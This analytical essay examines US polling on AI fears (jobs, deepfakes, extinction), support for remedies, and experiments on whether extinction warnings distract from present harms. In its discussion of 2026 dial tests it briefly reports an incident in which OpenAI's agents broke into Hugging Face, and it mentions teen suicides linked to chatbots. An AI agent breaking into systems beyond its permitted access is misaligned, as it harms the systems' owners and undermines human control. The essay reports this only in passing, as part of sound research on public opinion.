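| Workers, July 2023 | Very concerned about own job, hours or pay | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 30% |
| Black | 22% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 14% | 42% |

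The Black and Hispanic groups had about 150 workers each, so their margins of error are around eight points and the gap between them could be chance. The gap between either group and white workers is probably real, and direct experience may be one reason for it. Among all adults, 6% of Hispanic and 4% of Black respondents said they had already lost work or pay to AI, compared with 1% of white respondents. Among Hispanic respondents, 11% said a family member had, compared with 1% of white respondents.

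By 2026, young adults had also become the most pessimistic about the national job market. In March of that year, Quinnipiac University found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs, with Generation Z, the youngest adults, the most pessimistic. In YouGov's June 2023 poll, the pattern was reversed, and the youngest adults were among the least pessimistic. The two pollsters asked different questions, but the wording would need to have a very large effect to explain that reversal.

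### Education, sex and income

Graduates and non-graduates had different worries about AI. Public First let people choose up to three top risks from advanced AI. Among those without a degree, 47% chose unemployment and 27% chose misinformation, while 38% of graduates chose each. Non-graduates were also somewhat more likely to choose an AI takeover (32% against 26%), and much more likely to see a real risk that AI would cause civilisation to break down (32% against 20%). If a coalition's leaders were mostly graduates, as one might expect of researchers and journalists, judging public opinion by their own circle would have led them to overestimate concern about deepfakes and underestimate concern about jobs.

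Men and women differed mainly in how readily they gave an opinion. In June, 60% of men and 50% of women agreed with the CAIS statement, but almost equal shares disagreed (20% and 18%). A third of women and a fifth of men weren't sure. Men and women were about equally likely to expect fewer jobs (53% and 55%) and to call realistic images bad for society (38% and 40%). Men were much more likely to call the images good (32% to 20%), which may be why Fox News found women among the more concerned.

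Higher earners were also more likely to give an opinion on the CAIS statement. Agreement rose from 48% in households earning under $50,000 to 68% in those earning $100,000 or more, while "not sure" answers fell from 30% to 13%. In all three income groups, 53% to 57% expected fewer jobs. Concern for one's own job was slightly higher in the lowest income group (37%) than in the highest (30%).

### The groups an alliance would have needed

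In the July figures, the workers who felt exposed to AI job loss were disproportionately young, Black and Hispanic. Public First's March poll suggests that the same groups were also more open to warnings about catastrophe. An AI takeover was a top risk for 40% of Black and 39% of Hispanic respondents, compared with 25% of white respondents. Hispanic respondents were also the most likely to choose unemployment, at 55%. Between 29% and 31% of each group chose misinformation.

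The Hispanic figures are uncertain because Public First interviewed only 134 Hispanic people and weighted them to count as 378, so a few unusual answers could move the total. Morning Consult, which surveyed 379 Hispanic and 283 Black respondents, found no such pattern, with 65% of Hispanic, 64% of white and 60% of Black adults concerned about an existential threat. As with age, the groups answered similarly about a vague threat but differently about a literal takeover.

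The polls contain almost no information about union members and artists, the groups at the centre of the 2023 strikes. YouGov, Public First and Morning Consult broke their results down by a dozen or so traits, but not by union membership or creative work. Sample size is part of the reason. About 14 million Americans belonged to a union that year, so a poll of 2,000 adults would include roughly 110 of them, with a margin of error of nine points, and far fewer working artists. The closest substitute is Morning Consult's result for government employees, who are much more likely than private-sector workers to be in a union. Among government employees, 69% were concerned about an existential threat, against 65% of private-sector workers, a difference well within the margin of error for a group of 163. The strikes are evidence of what the guilds demanded from the studios, but they cannot show how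 many members also feared extinction.

### Party

Democrats and Republicans held most of these fears at similar rates. The best-known figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's July poll, in which 76% of voters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. The institute had an interest in showing consensus, but pollsters without that interest also found little difference between the parties.

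| Poll, 2023 | View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, April | Concerned about an existential threat | 66% | 57% | 64% |
| YouGov, June | Agree with the CAIS statement | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| Public First, March | AI takeover is a top risk | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Public First, March | Unemployment is a top risk | 45% | 40% | 45% |
| YouGov, June | Fewer US jobs | 50% | 54% | 59% |
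| YouGov, July | Concerned about own job, hours or pay (workers) | 43% | 31% | 29% |
| Public First, March | Misinformation is a top risk | 32% | 30% | 31% |
| YouGov, June | Hyper-realistic images are bad for society | 36% | 40% | 41% |

The widest gap was over people's own jobs, with Democratic workers 14 points more worried than Republican workers, even though Republicans were more pessimistic about the national job market. Democratic workers were also almost twice as likely to use AI tools at work at least weekly (30% against 16%), which may have made the threat easier to imagine.

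The gaps between Trump and Biden voters were sometimes larger. The news story *Poll* (2023), on the Reuters/Ipsos survey of May, reports that 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw a threat to humanity. In June, 67% of Trump voters and 52% of Biden voters expected fewer jobs. But Morning Consult found almost no difference in concern about an existential threat, at 65% of Trump voters and 64% of Biden voters. The Reuters/Ipsos gap may depend on the poll's wording, which asked people whether they agreed that AI "could" put humankind at risk. That ten-point gap is also much smaller than the 30-point gap between young and old on extinction, and most voters in both groups saw a threat.

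It is harder to tell whether the agreement lasted. Concern about extinction in YouGov's polls fell by nine points between April 2023 and March 2025, but only party tables for the repeated question would show whether it fell equally in both parties or mostly in one. The 2023 polls were taken when the public had been hearing about chatbots for a few months and most politicians had not yet taken a side, so they are a poor basis for assuming the same balance in 2025 or 2026.

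### Similar groups, different people

These tables don't show whether the same people held both fears. Hispanic respondents in the Public First poll were, as a group, unusually worried about unemployment, which 55% chose, and about an AI takeover, which 39% chose. Those shares add up to 94%, so it is possible that no Hispanic respondent chose both.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals are like from the averages of their group. In the classic demonstration, published in 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared literacy and immigration in the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less likely than other residents to be literate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where native-born literacy was high.

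With AI the mistake can go either way. People over 45 were more likely than the young both to expect fewer jobs and to dislike realistic images, which suggests that the two views went together. The size of that effect can be worked out from YouGov's June tables, if the four age groups made up about 20%, 25%, 33% and 22% of adult citizens (shares that reproduce the published totals). Suppose the two views were unrelated within each age group. Then the overlap in each group is the product of its two percentages:

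0.20 × 45% × 25% + 0.25 × 43% × 32% + 0.33 × 65% × 50% + 0.22 × 59% × 44% ≈ 22%.

If the two views were unrelated in the population as a whole, the overlap would be 54% × 39%, or about 21%. The striking age pattern in the table therefore adds about one percentage point. The true overlap depends almost entirely on how the views are related within each age group, which the tables don't show.

Opposite age patterns are equally weak evidence that different people held the two fears. Concern about extinction was highest among the young, and concern about national job losses was highest among the middle-aged. In the same calculation, with concern about extinction again falling in even steps from 60% to 30%, this difference lowers the overlap by less than one point. A modest link between the two fears within each generation would more than offset that.

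Group tables can still show that some people held both views when the two percentages add up to more than 100%. Among people aged 45 to 64 in June, 65% expected fewer jobs and 50% disliked realistic images, so at least 15% of them held both views. For the over-65s the minimum is 3%. Together, these minimums mean that at least about 6% of all adults held both views. The national totals of 54% and 39% add up to less than 100%, so they don't establish any overlap on their own.

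## Did the worried want the same remedies?

Most Americans in 2023 backed almost every restriction on AI that pollsters described to them, whichever danger it addressed. The widest list comes from Ipsos (2023), which asked 1,120 adults on 25 and 26 April about ten possible government actions and, in the same questionnaire, about protecting jobs. The table compares some of its results with those of other pollsters. The AIPI figures come from AI Impacts. AIPI's July poll gave voters brief arguments before asking about safety tests and image labels.

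| Danger the measure most obviously addresses | Measure | Poll, 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | YouGov, April | 57% | 22% |
| Catastrophe | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | AIPI, July | 49% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | Licences or certifications for AI developers | Ipsos, April | 74% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Proof of safety before release of any advanced model | AIPI, July | 65% | 11% |
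| Catastrophe | Ban on new research into AI | Public First, March | 24% | 48% |
| Job loss | Government action to prevent the loss of jobs | Ipsos, April | 63% | 26% |
| Job loss | Financial penalty on companies that replace workers with AI | Reuters/Ipsos, May | 62% | 20% |
| Job loss | New tax on the use of AI models | Public First, March | 33% | 35% |
| Deepfakes | Proof in every AI-generated image that a computer made it | AIPI, July | 76% | 9% |
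| Deepfakes | Notice to people who are dealing with an AI system | Ipsos, April | 81% | 10% |

The first column is a rough guide, because people could back the same measure for different reasons. Ipsos did not mention catastrophe when it asked about licences, so someone who feared fake videos or hacked bank accounts could reasonably have supported licensing. This helps the case for a joint movement, since one law can satisfy people who fear different things. But it also makes the 74% support for licences weak evidence of how many people wanted protection from a runaway machine.

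### Three ways to ask about a pause

The pause was the best-known safety demand of the year, and YouGov tested it most carefully. On 3 April its question quoted the open letter's warning about AI, and 69% supported a six-month pause while 13% opposed it. The question mentioned only the letter's supporters, which could have tilted the answers. A week later YouGov randomly assigned 1,000 citizens to three versions of the question. The first asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 57% supported it while 22% opposed it. The second repeated the original wording, and 61% were in favor and 19% against. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with great social and economic benefits, and 60% were in favor and 20% against.

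YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. Each version went to only about 330 people, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about seven points. The experiment rules out a very large effect, but not a moderate one. Support on the identical question was also eight points lower in the second poll than in the first, a bigger drop than chance would usually produce. The first poll ran just after the letter appeared and sampled all adults, while the second sampled only citizens and asked the questions in a different order. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

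Rethink Priorities found weaker support later in April, with 51% supporting a pause, 25% opposing it and 20% neutral. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, gave the opposing view of other leaders, and offered a neutral option.

Overall support then held steady through the summer. YouGov found 56% in favour and 20% against in June, and 58% in favour and 19% against in August. The share who *strongly* supported a pause rose from 30% to 36% between those polls, so support may have strengthened slightly.

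All these questions left people to decide what "some kinds of AI development" meant. A researcher would have taken this to mean training models larger than GPT-4, which is what the letter asked laboratories to stop. Other people may have pictured fake-video software or robots.

### What made support fall

Support for a pause was 49% when AIPI described it as legally enforced and as covering "advanced artificial intelligence research". That is seven points below YouGov's June figure, and opposition was five points higher. AIPI polled voters and YouGov polled citizens, so the different samples may explain part of the gap. Legal enforcement seems to have reduced support somewhat, but nearly twice as many people still favoured the pause as opposed it.

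The proposal to ban new AI research had far less support. Public First asked people to rate it from 1 (very bad idea) to 7 (very good idea), and only 24% gave it 5 or more. Public First asked this in mid-March, before the pause letter. The proposed ban covered all AI research, including medical research, so it was both broader and stricter than a pause.

Support probably depended on who stood to lose, since toughness alone does not explain the pattern. A financial penalty for companies that replace workers is a tough measure, yet 62% wanted one, while only 33% liked a new tax on the use of AI models. Robohorizon's blog post *What's the common thread between AI and robotics* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which about 63% supported banning any AI smarter than humans. That is also a tough measure, but its support was far above the 24% for banning research. A penalty falls on an employer, and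 a ban on superhuman AI takes away nothing that anyone has yet. A tax on AI use might reach ordinary users, and a research ban might stop a new medicine. If so, a coalition would have done best with demands on companies and on future systems, and badly with any that raised prices or withdrew products people liked.

How much support polls found for slowing AI down also depended on the choices they offered. In AIPI's July poll, 72% wanted slower development and deployment and 12% wanted them faster. Public First's March poll also offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, which 39% chose, while 33% chose to slow down and 11% to speed up. The pause letter came between the two polls and may have changed some minds, but AIPI's lack of a middle option probably explains much of the gap.

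### A catastrophic fear and a labour demand in one sample

The closest thing to a direct test of a joint movement is the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 9–15 May. In the toplines (Ipsos, 2023), 61% of 4,415 adults agreed that AI's uncontrollable effects could risk the future of humankind, and 62% agreed with the next statement, that companies replacing workers with AI "should pay a financial penalty to offset the increased unemployment".

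Those totals mean that at least 23% of the sample agreed with both statements, but the real overlap was probably much larger. On each statement, 17% answered "don't know". If these were the same people, everyone who agreed with either statement was among the other 83%, so at least 61 + 62 − 83 = 40% of the sample agreed with both. Even if the two answers had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 38%.

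The two parties leaned in opposite directions:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could risk the future of humankind | 59% | 67% | 60% |
| Companies should pay a penalty | 70% | 57% | 58% |

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see the danger, but less likely to want the penalty. With more than 1,600 people in each party's sample, both gaps are too large to be chance. An organiser could still have sought support from both parties, because each statement had a majority in both. If the answers to the two statements were unrelated within each party, 41% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans would have agreed with both.

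Both questions have weaknesses. The first is only about what AI *could* do, and the second assumes that unemployment will rise. They were two of four consecutive statements, all critical of AI or of companies using it, so people who tend to agree with statements would have agreed with both. Only 26% strongly agreed about the risk and 32% about the penalty, and those two groups might not have overlapped at all.

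### Did backing one measure go with backing another?

No pollster appears to have published a crosstab of support for a safety measure by support for a labour measure in 2023. In Ipsos's April poll, 74% supported licences and 63% supported government action on jobs, so at least 37% must have supported both. Another question found that 81% wanted people to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The three figures total 218%, so at least 18% must have supported all three. This minimum is the best evidence from 2023 that a single programme on safety, jobs and disclosure had a base of support.

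Rethink Priorities came closest to studying why people backed particular measures. It used statistical models of its April answers to check which beliefs went with support for a pause or for a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People who worried more about AI, expected more harm from it, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more likely to support a pause. Worry and belief in extinction also tended to go with support for the agency, but those links were not robust. The agency had 70% support and 21% opposition, so many of its supporters were evidently not thinking about catastrophe.

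Public First's results fit that reading. It reported majority support for an FDA-style agency in every group it tested, including groups with different views of the extinction risk. Its tables show slightly weaker support. Among all adults, 50% thought the agency was a good idea, but only 45% of Republicans, 47% of independents and 46% of people without a degree did. Those shares pass 50% only when people who answered "don't know" are excluded.

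The tables also suggest that slowing AI development and having an agency regulate it appealed to somewhat different people. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want development slowed (43% against 29%) but less likely to want the agency (45% against 59%). Rethink Priorities also found Democrats more supportive of federal regulation, but it found no party difference in support for the pause, possibly because respondents imagined companies pausing voluntarily.

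Age differences depended on the remedy. Among people aged 25 to 34, 33% called a ban on new AI research a good idea, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over. But older people were slightly more likely to want development slowed (37% against 33%), so at least about 65% of the older people who wanted this did not favour a ban. In Rethink Priorities' poll, the oldest group was also the most supportive of a pause, although YouGov had found the oldest adults the least worried about extinction. Much of the support for slowing AI must therefore have come from people who disliked it for reasons other than fear of extinction.

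The same problem affects job worry. In Public First's poll, 55% wanted governments to try to prevent AI from taking human jobs, while 33% wanted AI development slowed. So at least two in five of those who wanted jobs protected, or 22% of adults, did not ask for slower development. They might have joined a campaign for penalties or retraining instead.

The demands of writers and artists were narrower still. Public First asked what material companies should be allowed to use when they train AI models on text and images. The most popular answer, chosen by 32%, was only work whose creators had given explicit permission, while 19% said anything whose creators had not opted out and 21% said anything publicly available. Ipsos found more support for vaguer proposals, with 66% in favour of regulating training data and 64% in favour of new definitions of copyright in works that AI creates. A strict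 consent rule might slow AI companies by denying them data, which would please pause campaigners, but a company that paid for its data could go on building larger models.

### Distrust of the regulator

Nearly every measure in the table needs a government to enforce it, and most Americans doubted that theirs could. In an April Fox News poll of registered voters, 76% thought it very or somewhat important that the federal government regulate AI, but 59% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so properly, so at least 35% held both views. In June, Ipsos found that 27% trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72% did not.

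Most Americans distrusted companies too. Ipsos' *Americans hold mixed opinions on AI* (2023) reports that 75% had little or no trust in companies to develop AI with the public's well-being in mind. Yet 53% thought companies were responsible for limiting AI's risks, and 44% thought the government was. People may have been assigning blame, as one might hold a factory responsible for its pollution without trusting it to clean up. In the Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023), commissioned by an advocacy group, only 41% of voters chose a statement that Congress should drive AI policy because it represents the public interest, even though that wording favored Congress.

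People could be distrustful and still want rules. GZERO Media's *Exclusive Poll* cites a 2023 Pew finding that 67% of Americans feared the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. In October AIPI found that 64% wanted U.S. regulation like the European Union's AI Act, and 75% wanted the government to restrict what companies can do when training models. AIPI had an interest in those answers, but Ipsos had found similar support in July, when 71% wanted Congress to write into law the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had made to the White House.

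In Ipsos's late April poll, 38% wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI, 49% wanted a minor role and 13% wanted none. Yet 74% supported licensing every developer, which sounds like a major role. At least 36% of the sample therefore backed licences while wanting government to have a minor role or none. These people could easily withdraw their support once a proposal came with a budget and inspectors.

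Safety campaigners and workers might also have looked to different authorities. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters in October who should manage the risks of advanced AI, more than half chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations, and about a quarter chose technology companies. An international body might oversee the largest models, but a penalty for laying off workers in Ohio needs an American law to impose it and an American agency to collect it.

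### The costs that questions left out

Few of these questions mentioned a measure's drawbacks. Ipsos's respondents were evenly divided over whether AI's benefits outweighed the potential job loss (43% agreed and 42% disagreed), but 63% of the same people wanted the government to prevent that loss. Since only 42% disagreed, at least a third of those who wanted action must have thought the benefits outweighed the job loss or had no opinion. In a British poll in 2023, Ipsos found that 64% wanted new laws to prevent AI job losses, while 46% thought businesses should embrace AI at work if it saved time and resources. These views are compatible, because someone can want efficient offices and protection for the people who work in them. But voters who held both would welcome AI under some conditions, and a campaigner for a pause might have struggled to keep their support.

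Image labels, by contrast, placed almost no burden on the public and let AI development continue, which may be why they attracted so little opposition. By March 2024, very large majorities of voters in both parties supported proposals on deepfakes and on AI decisions with the potential for harm, according to *Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a University of Maryland survey. A coalition could have included labels without losing supporters, but labels would have done nothing about lost jobs or loss of control of AI.

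In 2024, Public First repeated and extended its list of policies. Again, more people opposed than supported a ban on new research and a tax on AI use, while majorities supported labels, legal liability for AI companies and disclosure of how companies train their models. Public First then asked people to choose between keeping the United States at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries such as China took the lead. People preferred staying at the frontier by 43% to 35%, and both parties were divided. The poll doesn't measure opinion in 2023, but it tests an argument that opponents of a pause were already making then, and it shows that much of the support for caution could depend on leaving rival countries out of the question.

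Later pollsters have tried to present both sides from the start. The August 2025 questionnaire of the Program for Public Consultation (2025), a group associated with the University of Maryland, first describes AI's new capacities and efficiencies, then the concerns about it. No pollster asked the 2023 public about a pause, a jobs penalty and image labels together in this way, with the drawbacks of each. The high support in the table is therefore best read as the share of people willing to consider each proposal before hearing the case against it.

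## Does warning about one danger weaken concern about another?

A movement of both striking writers and people who feared extinction would have had to talk to the same audience about jobs, fake videos and catastrophe. In 2023 several well-known critics of AI thought that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from AI's other dangers. On 15 May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to stop mistaking science fiction for science and to concentrate on present problems. *Nature* published an editorial in June, and AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* reprints its main argument. The editors thought the idea of an all-powerful machine made governments compete to build it, which brought technology firms investment and weakened the case for regulating them. They also complained that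 it let executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender tied the complaint to labour in a Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They counted wage theft, layoffs and the Hollywood studios' plans for AI among the real harms, and accused AI companies of using imaginary dangers to misdirect regulators. The print headline was "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". If they were right, a movement that warned about both kinds of danger would have undermined itself, because each warning about extinction would have reduced concern about wages or bias. Brauner and Chan (2023) disagreed, arguing in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that people could take doomsday seriously and still talk about present harms, but neither side had experimental evidence.

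The complaint that extinction warnings were a distraction covered two claims. One was that people who read about extinction might worry less about bias or job losses. The other was that newspapers, legislators and charitable funders might spend their limited time and money on extinction instead. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that for each supposed effect of extinction talk, such as extra hype or investment, critics must show that the effect occurred, that the talk caused it, and that it drew attention from present harms. ChatGPT, for instance, may have done more than extinction talk to cause the investment boom, and it could have caused the fear as well.

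The evidence from institutions in late 2023 was mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers. For a joint movement, though, the claim about people matters more, because organisers can choose their own agenda but not how listeners react to it. An experiment can measure that reaction.

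### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran that experiment three times in 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody took part twice. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

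Each person was randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Because assignment was random, the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand, so the headlines probably caused any sizeable difference afterwards.

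Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed two judgements, so in May they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table gives the difference in average rating between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none.

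| Experiment, 2024 | What people rated | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| June | Same | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| June | Same | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| February | AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| June | Same | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
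| June | Same | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | Same | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Same | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone, so the last column corrects for the number of tests.

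The extinction headlines frightened people a little. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step and the rest not moving. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm are also positive, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. In February the headlines clearly raised AI's perceived capability for immediate harm, by 0.18, as if a warning about one danger had made AI look more dangerous in general. The effect in June was weaker and could be due to chance.

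The exception is the May result on impact, where extinction headlines lowered ratings of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten. The p-value narrowly misses the significance threshold. The same readers rated immediate harms as somewhat more likely, so they may have decided that bias and misinformation were probable but seemed minor compared with extinction. The drop did not recur in June. Working back from June's unadjusted p-value (0.45) gives a 95% interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, which is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as May's. The results might differ because the May sample was half British, or because each person in it rated only one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Averaging the two impact results gives a fall of about 0.16 points.

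The evidence therefore goes against a large distraction effect but does not rule out a small one. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, citing the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

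In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They judged both kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened. Participants also distinguished between the two kinds of risk, which loaded on separate factors in a factor analysis, though separate factors can still be correlated.

The Zurich study's published effects combine immediate harms, including bias, misinformation and job losses, so a rise in concern about misinformation could mask a fall in concern about jobs. Questionnaires also remind people of whatever they ask about, so someone who now thought only about extinction would still rate biased software as a serious problem when asked. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as human, accepts that the Zurich result is evidence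 against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether warnings about extinction divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Critics have not dropped the institutional claim either. In May 2026, Bender still described companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

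### Which messages people chose

A message that doesn't weaken other concerns may still not move anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk and favours starting with everyday harms, so the result suited them. They wrote three messages on each of six themes and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

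Their method, maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, forces a choice. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the 18 messages at random. The respondent picked the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. Over 15 questions a person saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is

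(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

A message shown 3,500 times scores +0.2 if people choose it as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 500 times. It scores zero if they choose it as best and worst equally often.

| Theme | Result | Who responded most |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent across its three messages | People aged 65 and over, and women |
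| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest |
| Inequality | Worst more often than best | Ages 25–34 |
| Mental health | Below zero, because of one unpopular message | Ages 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Ages 18–24, who still ranked it only fourth |

Forced choice avoids a weakness of many of the 2023 polls. A person can say they are "very concerned" about all 16 dangers on a list, but can't call all four messages the best. I estimate from the design that about a quarter of the questions put a jobs message beside an extinction message, so each person faced that comparison about four times.

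MaxDiff scores are purely relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero, and one theme has to come last even if all six are powerful. The lowest score therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to warnings about extinction, only that they found the other themes more compelling.

An online test also measures what people think would move them, which is a weak guide to what they do. If a jobs message brought two readers in a thousand to a rally and an extinction message brought one, the jobs message would be twice as effective, but few readers would turn up for either. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the theme that scored highest, may therefore produce little collective action unless somebody first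 persuades workers that their problem is political.

Averages can also hide a small group of highly committed people, and a movement needs them as well as a large number who sign petitions. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved the existing safety community to act, though they think its members are unusual in this. A message that most people rank last could still recruit organisers. A better test would send different appeals to randomly chosen people and count who turned up. Hoes and Gilardi's earlier experiments went part of the way by including a petition for responsible AI development, and they have deposited their data for others to analyse.

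### Worry and motivation together

The two results are compatible because people in the Zurich study could raise their rating of extinction without lowering anything else, while people in the message test had to reject three other messages to choose one about jobs. Similarly, in the April 2023 polls, far more people said they were concerned about extinction by AI than picked AI when they had to choose one likely cause.

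Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low score for extinction to people avoiding reminders of their own death, underestimating exponential growth, and finding it hard to engage with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these explanations in the case of AI. The Zurich experiments are some evidence against the idea that people shut out the message, because readers of extinction headlines raised their estimates of the danger. The lack of a personal connection fits both results better, since a reader can accept that a danger is real and still see no reason to act on it right away.

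This suggests that a joint campaign could probably have mentioned extinction to worried workers without much weakening their concern about work, but would have done better to open with jobs. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries. Among the groups it judged easiest to mobilise, one worried mainly about its own jobs and finances. Another, older and better off, felt secure at work but worried about future generations, AI in warfare and existential risk. A campaign only about wages would have had less to offer that second group, which is another reason to keep both messages.

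Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over everyday harms like job loss will lead to general rules, such as testing before release, independent audits and liability, that also reduce catastrophic risk. But they acknowledge that campaigns about these harms could achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

### Tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the Zurich experiments as of late 2026. The most relevant related work is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences persuade them. Engagious tested scripts on conservative and liberal men and women in two rounds, in July and August. The scripts began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to catastrophe,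 and ended with proposals for regulation.

In the first round, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not, and catastrophe sounded like conjecture. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session, and it horrified many of them. Engagious concluded that the script's arc worked with both liberals and conservatives.

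These groups were small and had no control. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an open admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the tests can't isolate the effect of the incident. In the first round, participants supported six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is a more useful finding for alliances.

Longer arguments can persuade people who are willing to listen to them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was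 no comparison group. The survey also had no questions on jobs or deepfakes, so it can't show whether warning about extinction weakens concern about them.

In *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, a volunteer for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, describes voters who would readily discuss losing control of AI, and says this openness had developed in the previous six months. Commenters doubted that voters meant the same thing by "loss of control" as the volunteer did. One argued that many people take it to mean that companies, employers and governments use AI in ways nobody can influence. That ambiguity would help a coalition recruit, but it could hurt the coalition later. Another contributor expected that a credible movement to stop AI would threaten a recession and so split people who feared for their jobs from people who feared extinction.

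### What carries back to 2023

The Zurich experiments took place between eight months and just over a year after the CAIS statement, so their participants were close to the public of 2023. But by February 2024, everyone in the control group had lived through a year of headlines about extinction. If that coverage had already reduced concern about jobs, it would have done so in all four groups, and the experiments could not have detected it. The 2023 polls show little sign of this, since workers grew more pessimistic about jobs in their industry in the two months after the statement, though the actors' strike could have masked a small distraction effect.

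Some people in 2023 did treat concern as limited. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 26% of the public disagreed with the statement, and 36% of those who explained why (roughly 9% of the public) said that other priorities mattered more. They mentioned climate change especially often, so many of them put a problem unrelated to AI ahead of extinction by AI.

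The message test is harder to apply to 2023. The jobs theme would probably have scored well then too, since Public First's respondents that March ranked unemployment as the most important of seven AI risks. The children theme owes more of its strength to later events. Participants in the 2025 focus groups kept returning to the suicides of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who had used chatbots, whose cases reached the news in October 2024 and August 2025. The test also left out deepfakes, which topped YouGov's list of worries in August 2023, so it doesn't measure how a message about them would have performed.

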